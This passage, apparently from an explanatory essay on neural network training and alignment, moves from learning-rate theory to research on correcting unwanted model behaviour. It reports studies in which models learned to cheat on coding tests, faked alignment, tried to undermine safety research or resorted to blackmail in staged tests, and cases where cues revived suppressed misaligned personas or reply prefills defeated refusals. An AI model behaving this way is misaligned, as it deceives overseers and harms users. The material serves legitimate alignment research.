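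Engineers also need to adjust the learning rate for the length of training. Marin's recipe multiplies it by (2.5 billion / number of tokens)^0.3, which reduces it to about a fifth for a run of 600 billion tokens.

Larger models are also less sensitive to their settings. In experiments by Lourie and colleagues, 7.9% of random combinations of settings came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. They recommend tuning small models thoroughly and then scaling up by simple rules. Some problems can still appear only in the large run, such as the sudden jumps in loss that DeepSeek's engineers encountered while training *DeepSeek-V4*.

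### The edge of stability

Another regularity involves the curvature of the loss around the current weights, which is how fast the slope changes as the weights change. In the one-parameter model from the beginning, whose loss is (2w − 6)², the slope changes by 8 whenever w changes by 1, so the curvature is 8. Gradient descent settles down only if the learning rate is below 2 divided by the curvature, here 2/8 = 0.25. At exactly 0.25, w jumped between 1 and 5 forever. With many parameters, the limit depends on the sharpness, which is the curvature in the direction where it is greatest.

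In a network with several layers, the sharpness changes as the weights move. For the two-layer model y = vux with the same data point, any u and v whose product is 3 give zero loss, and the sharpness is then 8(u² + v²). It is 80 for the weights 1 and 3, but 50 for 1.5 and 2. With a learning rate of 0.03, the limit on sharpness is 2/0.03, or about 67. Gradient descent can therefore settle at the second pair but not the first, which makes the learning rate one source of implicit bias.

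In 2021, Cohen and colleagues found that when image classifiers are trained on the full dataset at every step, the sharpness rises to about this limit, 2 divided by the learning rate, and then stays there. Researchers call this the edge of stability. An engineer who halves the learning rate can expect the sharpness to level off about twice as high.

*Rod Flow* (2026) divides training into three phases. At first the loss falls steadily while the sharpness rises. When the sharpness reaches the limit, the gradient spikes and fluctuates sharply. Later the gradient becomes smooth again and the sharpness stays at the limit. As Simon and colleagues explain, training does not diverge because growing oscillations push the weights towards flatter regions, which lowers the sharpness again. For several optimizers, researchers can now model the whole path of training on realistic networks as smooth descent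 with a penalty on curvature.

It is less clear why the sharpness rises. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) concludes that it rises only if it starts below the level where it would settle and the effective learning rate lets it increase. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) explains that the sharpness over the full dataset can be misleading when training uses small batches, so researchers need measures that account for the noise between batches. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) reports that the edge of stability is widespread in language model pretraining, though it depends on batch size and learning rate.

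Knowing the sharpness helps an engineer keep training stable. How it affects the features that a network learns is still an open question.

### The case for a learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues see results like these as the beginnings of a science they call "learning mechanics". Because the obstacle is the complexity of training and not any lack of access to it, they expect progress to be possible. Physicists often have to infer the equations of a system from limited observations. Researchers who study neural networks already have the equations and can repeat an experiment cheaply, so they can look for regularities and test them quickly. Simon and colleagues offer five lines of evidence that this will lead to a theory:

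1. Researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly, including the deep linear networks that learn strong patterns before weak ones.
2. Networks become simpler to describe as their size approaches infinity, because the behaviour of the whole population of units matters more than that of any single one.
3. Some overall measurements follow simple laws, such as scaling laws and the edge of stability.
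4. Researchers can separate the effects of many training settings from one another, as µP does for width and learning rate.
5. Different systems often behave alike. For example, image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

They say such a theory would describe "coarse aggregate statistics" and predict the average case accurately, but would not set strict bounds on the worst case. They consider it almost hopeless to follow individual parameters in practical systems, and they warn that most aggregate measurements follow no simple law, or at least none yet found. They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. In this comparison, a model's capabilities, personality and goals belong to psychology, the level furthest from the theory.

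### What the average loss leaves out

A model's behavior in rare situations can change a lot while its average loss barely changes. Suppose the average loss is 2, and one token in 100,000 comes from a rare situation. If the model's probability for the right token there falls from 37% to 0.25%, its loss on those tokens rises from 1 to 6, but the average rises by only 0.00005. A forecast of the average loss that is off by 0.2% has an error of 0.004, 80 times as large as that rise.

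Situations that never occur in the test text do not affect the average loss. Liao and Liang's models all answered almost every question correctly, but they responded differently to edited documents that training had never included. Engineers could not have predicted this difference from even a perfect forecast of the models' loss.

A pretraining forecast also doesn't cover the later training stages that produced effects such as the goblins. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) extends the idea to reinforcement learning with a joint law, fitted to models with 20 to 680 million parameters. The law predicted results with low error for two model sizes left out of the fit, 32 and 410 million parameters. Predictions for models with 1 or 2 billion parameters are less certain, according to the paper. Engineers could use an accurate forecast of this kind to learn how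 well a model will perform after reinforcement learning, but they would still have to find out how it earns its reward.

### Forecasting particular abilities

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined results on 46 tasks from an earlier study. Performance on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, it got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated or showed no trend.

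Small changes in the set-up could also change the pattern. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, one group's models followed a clean trend, while the scores of another group's models rose and fell. The groups used some of the same training data but differed in details such as the number of answer choices. In another comparison, measuring the loss on computer code instead of web text reversed which of two training datasets looked better.

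*Small-Scale Experiments* relies on a more encouraging finding by other researchers, that models with the same loss have the same abilities as long as the pretraining data stay fixed. This is compatible with the irregular results, because engineers can use the finding to predict a model's abilities from those of another model with the same loss, but no earlier model has the same loss when a new one reaches a record low.

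Part of the difficulty comes from how benchmarks measure ability. Suppose three models of increasing size give the right option in a multiple-choice question probabilities of 0.15, 0.25 and 0.30, while the most likely wrong option stays at 0.28. The probability of the right option rises steadily, but only the largest model answers correctly. To predict that change, an engineer would also have to forecast the probabilities of the wrong options. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2025) examines this problem in five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks.

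Marin saw the same effect in its smaller models, whose accuracy stayed near chance while the underlying probabilities improved smoothly. It therefore forecasts the probabilities first, then converts them into accuracy using data from other models. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that forecasts a model's later accuracy from its loss and accuracy early in a run, with an error of 1.99%. This could help a developer decide whether to continue a run, but the forecast is only available after the run has started.

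The average loss is also a poor guide to reasoning performance when models come from different developers. The researcher Patel tried to rank a varied group of models on reasoning benchmarks without running them. Rankings based on the loss had a correlation of 0.36 with the true rankings, where 1 would mean the same order. Using measures of how each model handled the individual tokens of an expert's solution raised the correlation to 0.81.

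### The order in which abilities appear

The order in which models acquire abilities may be more regular. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the hypothesis that pretraining follows an "implicit curriculum", with simple skills appearing before the skills that combine them, in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* They wrote 91 short tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", and combinations of them, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tested checkpoints of models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, and noted when each model first passed a fixed accuracy on each task.

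Tasks appeared in a similar order even in models trained on different data. The rank correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying came first, and multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning came late. Combined tasks appeared no earlier than their components in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases the combined task came before one of its components, and in 3 it came before both.

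The agreement depends on how one defines when an ability appears. When Liu and colleagues set the threshold relative to each model's own best score, the correlations dropped substantially. They suggest that a weak model can reach most of its best score early without being able to do the task well. The time at which an ability appeared also varied between models, so a developer cannot predict from the order alone when to expect it.

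Liu and colleagues also predicted how a model's accuracy on a combined task would change during training. They compared the model's internal representation of that task with its representations of other tasks, then estimated the task's accuracy curve from the curves of the most similar tasks. The predictions accounted for 68% to 84% of the variation on average, depending on the model. This measure reflects the shape of a curve more than its height. The predicted accuracy was off by an average of about 20 percentage points for the smallest model and between 7 and 14 points for most of the others.

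The method cannot replace a forecast made before training, because it needs the same model's results on other tasks. It also calculates a task's representation only from prompts the model answers correctly, so the model must already have some of the ability in question. All 91 tasks have short answers that a program can check, and it is unknown whether habits such as flattery or cheating on tests appear in an equally regular order.

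### Has the theory reached frontier models?

Simon and colleagues admit that theory plays little part in everyday deep learning practice. Critics of learning mechanics say it has mostly explained what experimenters had already found. They grant that µP is useful, but argue that engineers could have arrived at it by experiment or from very simple models. They add that learning mechanics does not try to identify the algorithm a particular network has learned, which someone auditing a model would want to know.

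Simon and colleagues reply that a theory of large language models will take a long time, but that partial theories are already useful. Their examples are scaling laws, rules for transferring settings, new optimizers and methods for tracing a model's outputs to its training data. Scaling laws are weaker support for theory than the other examples, because researchers discovered them by measurement and still cannot derive the exponents.

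Other critics think an account of the data is missing. They argue that the mathematics of learning has become sophisticated but explains little about language models, which suggests that the important structure is in the text that models learn from. An account of the data might explain, for instance, why training a model on insecure code changes its answers about boredom.

Simon and colleagues agree that the field needs a theory of data, which they list as an open problem, but they think it also needs a theory of how a network learns from the data. The experiment with digits and tell-tale pixels supports the second claim, because changing only the optimizer changed which cue the classifier relied on more.

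## How well does further training correct unwanted behaviour?

When a trained model behaves badly, its developers usually train it further. They can change the data, the reward, the instructions in the prompt or a penalty in the loss. This control is as indirect as in the original training, because gradient descent again determines which weights change, starting from whatever solution the earlier stages reached.

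### Training on preferences

The standard method of correction is preference training. People, or another model, compare two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second network learns to predict these choices, and its predictions serve as the reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the second network and trains on the pairs themselves. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give its loss, which for one pair is

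loss = −log σ(β × [log(p_good / q_good) − log(p_bad / q_bad)])

Here p is the probability the model in training gives a reply, q is the probability the original model gives it, β is a constant that engineers choose, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the good reply's probability while halving the bad one's, the loss falls to 0.22.

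The loss depends only on replies in the dataset, so training affects behaviour elsewhere through shared weights, as with the chatbot's playful style. Suppose the probability of some bad behaviour is σ(a + bn), where n is 1 when the model works as an agent, using tools over many steps, and 0 when it chats. If a is 0 and b is 3, the model misbehaves 50% of the time in chats and 95% of the time as an agent. Training on chats alone can change only a, because the slope for b is zero when n is 0. When a reaches −4, the rate is 1.8% in chats but still 27% in agentic tasks, and few bad chat replies remain to correct.

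### A model that learned to cheat on coding tasks

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research described a real case of this kind in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They took a pretrained model and told it about ways to cheat on programming tests, either in its prompt or through further training on synthetic documents (machine-written texts that resemble pretraining data). They then applied reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, and the model learned to cheat. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes and discusses their results in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*.

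When the model began to cheat during training, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals, pretended to share its developers' aims and tried to undermine safety research. The models trained on insecure code showed emergent misalignment too, but here the narrow signal came from realistic reinforcement learning.

The researchers then gave the model ordinary RLHF safety training with chat-like prompts. Afterwards it behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned in agentic tasks. A developer who ran only the chat tests would have concluded that the correction had worked.

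Anthropic had found a similar gap in Claude 4, a model family released in 2025 that sometimes resorted to blackmail in staged agentic tests. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report that nearly all of Claude 4's preference data came from chats without tools. They concluded that training had mostly failed to cover such situations, so the model followed patterns from pretraining, including stories about rogue AI. They had also considered whether training had rewarded the bad behaviour. One piece of evidence for their conclusion is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude.

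MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried removing examples of cheating from the training data. This did not help, and Mowshowitz explains that the remaining examples contained enough other evidence to reproduce the effect. Filtering did work in *Countdown-Code* (2026), where researchers removed cheating from a small Qwen model's demonstrations before reinforcement learning, and cheating stayed near zero throughout. Filtering removes the direct training signal for a behaviour only from examples that the filter recognises.

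Three remedies worked in Anthropic's experiment. The most direct was to close the loopholes so that cheating earned no reward. Mowshowitz reports that when cheating was impossible about half the time, the misalignment was roughly half as strong. But developers have to find the loopholes first, and a reader of the essay objects that this remedy will stop working once models are better programmers than the people who check them.

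The second remedy was more varied RLHF. Kutasov and colleagues tested a related idea by adding descriptions of tools and more complex instructions to chat-based safety tasks. The users' requests stayed the same, and the tools were never useful for the task. Behaviour in staged agentic tests still improved faster than with the plain chats, by a small but statistically significant amount. In the two-weight example, varied training includes cases where n is 1, so it can change b as well as a. But varied training doesn't determine what the model does in situations that differ from training in ways nobody thought to vary.

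The third remedy left both the tasks and the reward unchanged.

### Permission to cheat

In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction to the training prompt, and this instruction permits or requests the unwanted behaviour. In one version, they tell the model that its only goal is to pass the tests and that cheating counts as aligned behaviour in this case. They leave the instruction out when they deploy the model.

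*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) argues that instructing the model to misbehave during training removes pressure on it to internalise the behaviour, much as an explicit request seems to do for insecure code. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of cheating on a task, and its training data contain a demonstration of cheating. The loss on the choice to cheat is 3.9, and its slope with respect to the score for cheating is −0.98. If an instruction to cheat already raises the probability to 90%, the loss is 0.1 and the slope is −0.1, so training pushes the score up about a tenth as hard.

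In reinforcement learning, the reward can still make cheating more common, but the prompt affects what else changes. If the prompt forbids cheating, one way for the model to cheat more is to follow instructions less, which could affect every other task. If the prompt allows cheating, the model can earn the same reward while following instructions, so the update need not make it worse in general.

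The instruction's wording matters, as this explanation predicts. Wichers and colleagues found that in supervised fine-tuning, instructions that brought out more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally gave better protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four settings. Tan and colleagues, in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that an instruction protected against emergent misalignment from insecure code only if it described the behaviour, and that an irrelevant phrase did not work.

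According to *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026), the method reduced broader misalignment by 75% to 90% in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment. The model still learned to cheat. Outsiders cannot repeat the measurement exactly because they don't have Claude's weights or Anthropic's training tasks, but two groups have tried the method on open models.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes training Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, with five training runs per condition. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned in general, but those trained with an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat. This suggests that inoculation prompts have a large effect, though the evidence comes from one model and one set of tasks.

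The UK AI Security Institute's partial replication was less favourable. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. When the researchers described the loopholes in the prompt and asked the models not to cheat, all four still learned to do so under most settings. Wider misalignment was inconsistent, and the four most misaligned models from these runs had average misalignment scores of only 4.0% to 6.4%. Some models that had learned about the loopholes from synthetic documents scored higher, mostly because of a single test.

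Golechha and colleagues found no clear benefit from inoculation, and misalignment on two of their tests was highest with inoculation prompts. But their experiment was a weak test of the method. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model once with each of six prompts, and penalised it for drifting from the original model. Their later runs suggested that misalignment would have been somewhat stronger without the penalty, leaving more for inoculation to prevent.

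Wichers and colleagues note that they studied only fine-tuning on demonstrations, and that developers must know in advance which behaviour they want to prevent. They also report that the method sometimes made a model more willing to comply with harmful requests, and that longer training sometimes weakened the protection. It can also slow learning. In *Countdown-Code*, inoculation brought cheating below 20%, but honest performance fell early in training and recovered only partly. With a direct penalty for cheating, honest performance recovered fully and kept improving, but that penalty requires a way to detect cheating during training.

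Critics also question how much the method achieves. In an exchange that Mowshowitz quotes, Oliver Habryka points out that when a task is crucial, developers cannot simply tell the model that cheating is acceptable. An OpenAI employee replies that such tasks ought to be verifiable by other means, and that the model will at least probably not be malicious. The reply depends on people being able to check the work, which is hardest when a capable model is trying to get a good evaluation.

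### Misbehaviour that returns with a cue

A correction can also make the unwanted behaviour depend on the prompt without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and good chat replies. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the prompt asked for answers in a format resembling the code examples, the rate rose to 25.0%. With only 20% insecure code, the rate in that format was still 22.3%.

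Training on good replies afterwards worked much better. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o first on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 good chat replies. With the code-like format, the model then gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time, still about ten times the rate for ordinary questions.

Inoculation can create new cues for the unwanted behaviour. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that led it to identify as Hitler in 31% of its answers when a particular formatting request was present. They then repeated the training with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. This suppressed the persona in nine of ten models when the new instruction was absent, but when it was present, those nine identified as Hitler in close to 100% of their answers. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back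 in some models. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts best revived a suppressed behaviour when they put the model in an internal state like the one it had during training, and that similar wording was a weaker predictor.

The results may be better for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own outputs. To imitate this, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions, paired with an instruction to answer falsely. When GPT-4.1 had written the answers itself, repeating the instruction after training led to misaligned replies to other questions 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written them. Instructions that were only similar to the original, or opposite to it, no longer had any effect. Training on a model's own answers also helped with DeepSeek-V3.1 but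 not with Qwen3-32B.

### Teaching reasons and principles

Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples to correct its behaviour in staged agentic dilemmas, where it could pursue its assigned goal by unethical means. They then measured how often each resulting model misbehaved in three tests.

| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
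| Similar dilemmas, in which the model declines to misbehave | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with replies that reason about ethics | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of these reasoned replies | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice examples are the most impressive because they differ most from the tests. In them, a person has to make the decision, and the model only advises that person. The quality of the examples mattered a great deal. Before training, Anthropic had Claude rewrite each reply to fit its constitution, which sets out the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. Without this step, the rate was 19%.

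Adding reasons to the demonstrations doesn't change the loss, but the model also has to predict the explanation for a choice, and the same explanation presumably applies to many situations. The model trained on advice also did best in a broader automated assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on staged dilemmas, almost never used blackmail in the original test, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

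Developers can also train a model on documents that teach principles before they train it on conversations. This stage uses next-token prediction, as in pretraining, so it influences how the model predicts an AI will act without directly rewarding any action. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on texts about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AI. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a related experiment with a smaller model, the benefits of training on documents about the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning on safety tasks.

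OpenAI got a negative result with a different set of documents. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) had reported that training a model on more text about well-behaved AI improved its alignment, and that the effect persisted after preference training. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI trained a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents from that project, then trained it to reason about mathematics, code and other subjects. The documents improved the model's answers to multiple-choice questions similar to those the documents were based on. In agentic tests, it behaved no better on average than models trained on stories about badly behaved AI or on no such stories.

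The two companies used different documents, and OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, so documents may help mainly when later training reinforces the same principles. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found such an interaction between documents and later training. Two models with identical fine-tuning adopted different values, depending on which written principles were discussed in the documents they had been trained on beforehand.

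Training on documents can also fail while appearing to succeed. Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating on tests as a useful way to find flaws, hoping that this would work like an inoculation prompt. Afterwards the model spoke favourably of cheating, even when challenged. But when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models not trained on the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents. Documents that linked cheating to a particular style of moral reasoning had the intended effect. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override one from pretraining, though they did not establish the cause.

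Reinforcement learning can also reward general traits, such as honesty and openness to correction. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI added a small amount of this training to a model and compared it with another that had received the same amount of computation. The model with the added training did better on 44 of 53 other tests, including tests for deception and cheating. Behaviour improved in other fields even when the added conversations were only about health. The generalisation from narrow training that causes emergent misalignment can therefore also improve behaviour, provided that the reward identifies good behaviour correctly.

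Anthropic does not claim to have solved the problem. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating, and their tests cannot rule out harmful actions in other situations. In later case studies, Anthropic found other concerning behaviour by exploring new simulated settings.

### Safeguards during fine-tuning

Companies that let customers fine-tune their models need safeguards that work without knowing what the customers' data will teach. A common safeguard is a penalty like the one with which Soligo and colleagues kept bad advice narrow:

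loss = loss on the new data + λ × divergence from the original model

The divergence is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages all change, whether harmful or useful.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues compared this penalty with other safeguards in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025, presented at ICML 2026). They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. They also trained models on three harmless tasks: arithmetic in which symbols such as + and × had swapped meanings, questions in Faroese, and school mathematics, for which they used reinforcement learning. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers to general questions, averaged over the four bad datasets, and their accuracy on the harmless tasks.

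| Safeguard | Misaligned answers | Swapped arithmetic | Faroese | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 30.0% | 41.6% | 90.7% |
| Penalty for drift | 1.6% | 0% | 44.6% | 87.7% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 34.6% | 43.0% | 91.0% |
| 5% good examples, chosen at random | 2.2% | 28.5% | 40.9% | 91.3% |
| 5% good examples, specially selected | 1.0% | 36.1% | 40.3% | not tested |

The penalty prevented most of the misalignment, but it also stopped the model from learning the swapped arithmetic at all. The Faroese result suggests that this side effect may be uncommon in practice. Another method, which acts on the model's activations during training, reduced misalignment further but prevented any improvement in mathematics. Most of the figures come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little.

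Kaczér and colleagues selected the good examples by comparing the loss of deliberately misaligned models with that of an aligned one. Examples on which the misaligned models have a much higher loss are useful because a general shift towards bad behaviour would raise the model's loss on them, so including them in training favours a narrower change. The researchers left out refusals, which had made the model's other answers less coherent. The selected examples worked when the model was trained on insecure code, even though none of the misaligned models used to select them had been trained on code.

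With these examples, the model still learned the bad behaviour in the customer's data. Kaczér and colleagues count this as a success, because they wanted to prevent the spread without blocking the task. A company that also wants to prevent the narrow harm needs another safeguard.

Riché and colleagues doubt that penalising drift is a good general solution, because developers usually want useful lessons to generalise. In nine experiments that paired a wanted trait with an unwanted one, the penalty performed worst overall of the existing methods they compared. Inoculation prompting did better on average but was unreliable when a prompt could not bring out the unwanted trait before training, for instance because the model did not yet have the necessary ability.

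### Beyond the first few words

Safety training can also have little effect beyond the start of a reply. *Safety Alignment Should be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) found that it mainly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens. A model learned to begin with a refusal, but if something altered the opening, the rest of the reply could closely resemble one from a model without safety training.

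Lyu and colleagues explain this through the gradient. The slope of the loss with respect to the right token's score is p − 1, where p is the probability that the model already gives to that token. Suppose the first token of a refusal has a probability of 0.05 and a later token, which follows naturally from the opening, has a probability of 0.99. The slopes are −0.95 and −0.01, so the first token has 95 times as much influence. In the models they measured, later tokens had an average probability of only around 0.5, so the imbalance was smaller. But the first token still tends to have more influence whenever a model can already continue a refusal that it would not have started.

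Developers can reduce the problem by training on more than the opening of a reply. Qi and colleagues made models more robust by extending safety training deeper into the reply, and made that training more durable by limiting how much later fine-tuning could change the first tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) divided safety training into stages and measured how much it lowered the probability of each token in an unsafe reply. Between positions 20 and 100, the average reduction in log probability rose from 3.3 to 9.0, so a typical token went from about 27 times less likely to about 8,100 times less likely.

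Later fine-tuning can undo safety training, even when the new data are harmless. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) reports that targeted further training restored much of the lost safety, but attacks that supplied the opening of the model's reply still succeeded 44.5% of the time.

The effects of training for general traits may last longer. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned two models on bad medical advice, one of which had already received their beneficial-trait training. Both became worse at medical questions, but the model with the trait training kept much more of its good behaviour in other fields. The comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so the experiment cannot show whether the difference came from rewarding good traits or from reinforcement learning in general.

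## Can engineers shape a network's inner workings directly?

Changing the data, the reward or the prompt affects a network's inner workings only through its outputs, and changing the optimizer favours only broad kinds of solution. Some newer methods act inside the network during training. The mildest push its activations in a chosen direction, while the strictest don't use gradient descent at all.

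### Steering a model while it learns

In 2025, Chen and colleagues described persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits such as flattery. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that researchers find one by averaging the activations over replies that show the trait and subtracting the average over replies that don't. Adding the vector strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

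Preventative steering adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Pushing a model towards flattery during training helps prevent flattery later because the weights then need to change less to fit the training data. Suppose a trait has strength 0 in the original model, and a strength of 1 would fit the new data best. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they supply the whole 1. If engineers add a vector that supplies 0.8, the weights need to supply only 0.2, so the trait has a strength of 0.2 once the engineers remove the vector. Inoculation prompting works in much the same way, with an instruction in place of the vector.

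Chen and Arditi recommended preventative steering because it preserved scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, checked what else it changes. They fine-tuned three models on data full of flattery or hallucination (invented facts), which raised the models' scores for that trait to 89–100%. Then they repeated the fine-tuning with steering. The table shows the trait scores at the strongest steering setting. The last two columns show how often harmful requests succeeded after fine-tuning on the hallucination data.

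| Model | Flattery, steered | Hallucination, steered | Harmful requests, unsteered | Harmful requests, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

Steering only partly prevented the traits, so a single vector apparently does not supply the whole change that training on the data produces. MMLU scores hardly changed, but the hallucination vector affected the models' refusals far more than it affected hallucination. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have weakened those refusals, and steering may have largely counteracted this. The flattery vector had smaller side effects, which went in both directions. Harmful requests to Llama succeeded 11.9% of the time with steering and 8.2% without. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once.

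### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

Casademunt and colleagues proposed a related method in 2025, concept ablation fine-tuning, which deletes chosen directions from the activations instead of adding them. If h is the list of activations and v is a direction of length 1, the network continues its computation with

h − (h · v)v

For example, if v is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (2, 1), then h · v is 2 and the network continues with h − 2v = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along v. Any change to the weights that only moves the activations along v therefore does not affect the output. The slope for such a change is zero, so gradient descent does not make it.

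*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tests this kind of removal on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Before any fine-tuning, the model processed identical replies under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one careful. The differences in its activations gave a small set of directions, which were similar across four unrelated topics. Deleting these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad examples from a narrow topic cut misaligned answers to general questions from 27.7% to zero. Deleting the same number of random directions had no effect.

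The drawback was that the model no longer learned the narrow behaviour either. This hardly matters when the narrow behaviour is bad advice, but it would also stop an engineer from teaching the model something useful that relied on the same directions.

The location of the deletion also mattered. Deleting the directions from the gradient but not from the activations made no difference, as about 27% of answers were misaligned with or without it. Three methods of editing the weights after training failed too.

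### Choosing which weights learn

Unlike steering, which discourages a model from learning something, gradient routing lets the model learn it but controls which part of the network learns it. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues multiply chosen slopes by a mask during backpropagation. The mask is usually 1 or 0 and depends on the training example, so engineers can decide which examples change which weights.

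In the earlier example of a chatbot's playful style, the habit spread because training raised the weight a, which acts everywhere, along with b, which acts only in that style. If the engineers set the slope for a to zero on playful examples, those examples can change only b, and the habit stays within the playful style. The engineers can then remove the habit completely by setting b back to zero.

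Cloud and colleagues used the method to deal with a reward that covers only part of what an agent does. In a small grid world, they wanted an agent to walk to a diamond and avoid a ghost, but in many episodes the reward did not reflect which of the two the agent had reached. The agent could observe in advance which squares the reward covered. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to avoid a ghost on a covered square but to walk to a nearby ghost on an uncovered one.

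The researchers then gave the agent two modules. Whenever they knew which square the agent had reached, they updated only the module assigned to that square. After training, they used the diamond module alone. With information about 5% of squares, this agent did about as well as conventionally trained agents that had six times as much information. The approach depends on the agent still behaving sensibly with one module switched off, which the researchers say is not true in general.

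### Knowledge that engineers can delete

Most later work on gradient routing tries to isolate dangerous knowledge so that developers can delete it. Deleting knowledge after ordinary training is unreliable, and *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026) found no existing method that was both selective and hard to reverse.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a model with 254 million parameters on the English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. In each block of layers, they reserved 64 of 4,096 units and one of the 32 parallel parts of the attention layer. Articles labelled as biology could change only these weights. On some of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. At the end, they set the reserved weights to zero.

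They then fine-tuned the model on biology again and measured how much text it needed to get back to the level of an ordinary model.

| Method | Biology text needed to relearn |
|---|---|
| Removal after ordinary training | 13 million tokens |
| Training without biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Training without biology, medicine, chemistry or environment articles | 92 million tokens |
| Gradient routing | 92 million tokens |

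Part of this resistance comes from the routed model being slightly worse overall. On general subjects, it performed like an ordinary model trained with about 5% less computation. Shilov and colleagues compared it with a model trained without biology articles and stopped early enough to have the same general ability. In the later stages of relearning, the two models progressed at a similar rate.

Gradient routing has a clearer advantage over leaving data out when some of the labels are wrong or missing. In a test with English and Spanish stories, the researchers tried to remove Spanish from a model but left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the weights reserved for Spanish, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model would after training on 965,000 tokens of it. Cloud and colleagues had called this effect absorption. Once the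 reserved weights predict Spanish well, they also reduce the error on unlabelled Spanish text, so the other weights learn less from it.

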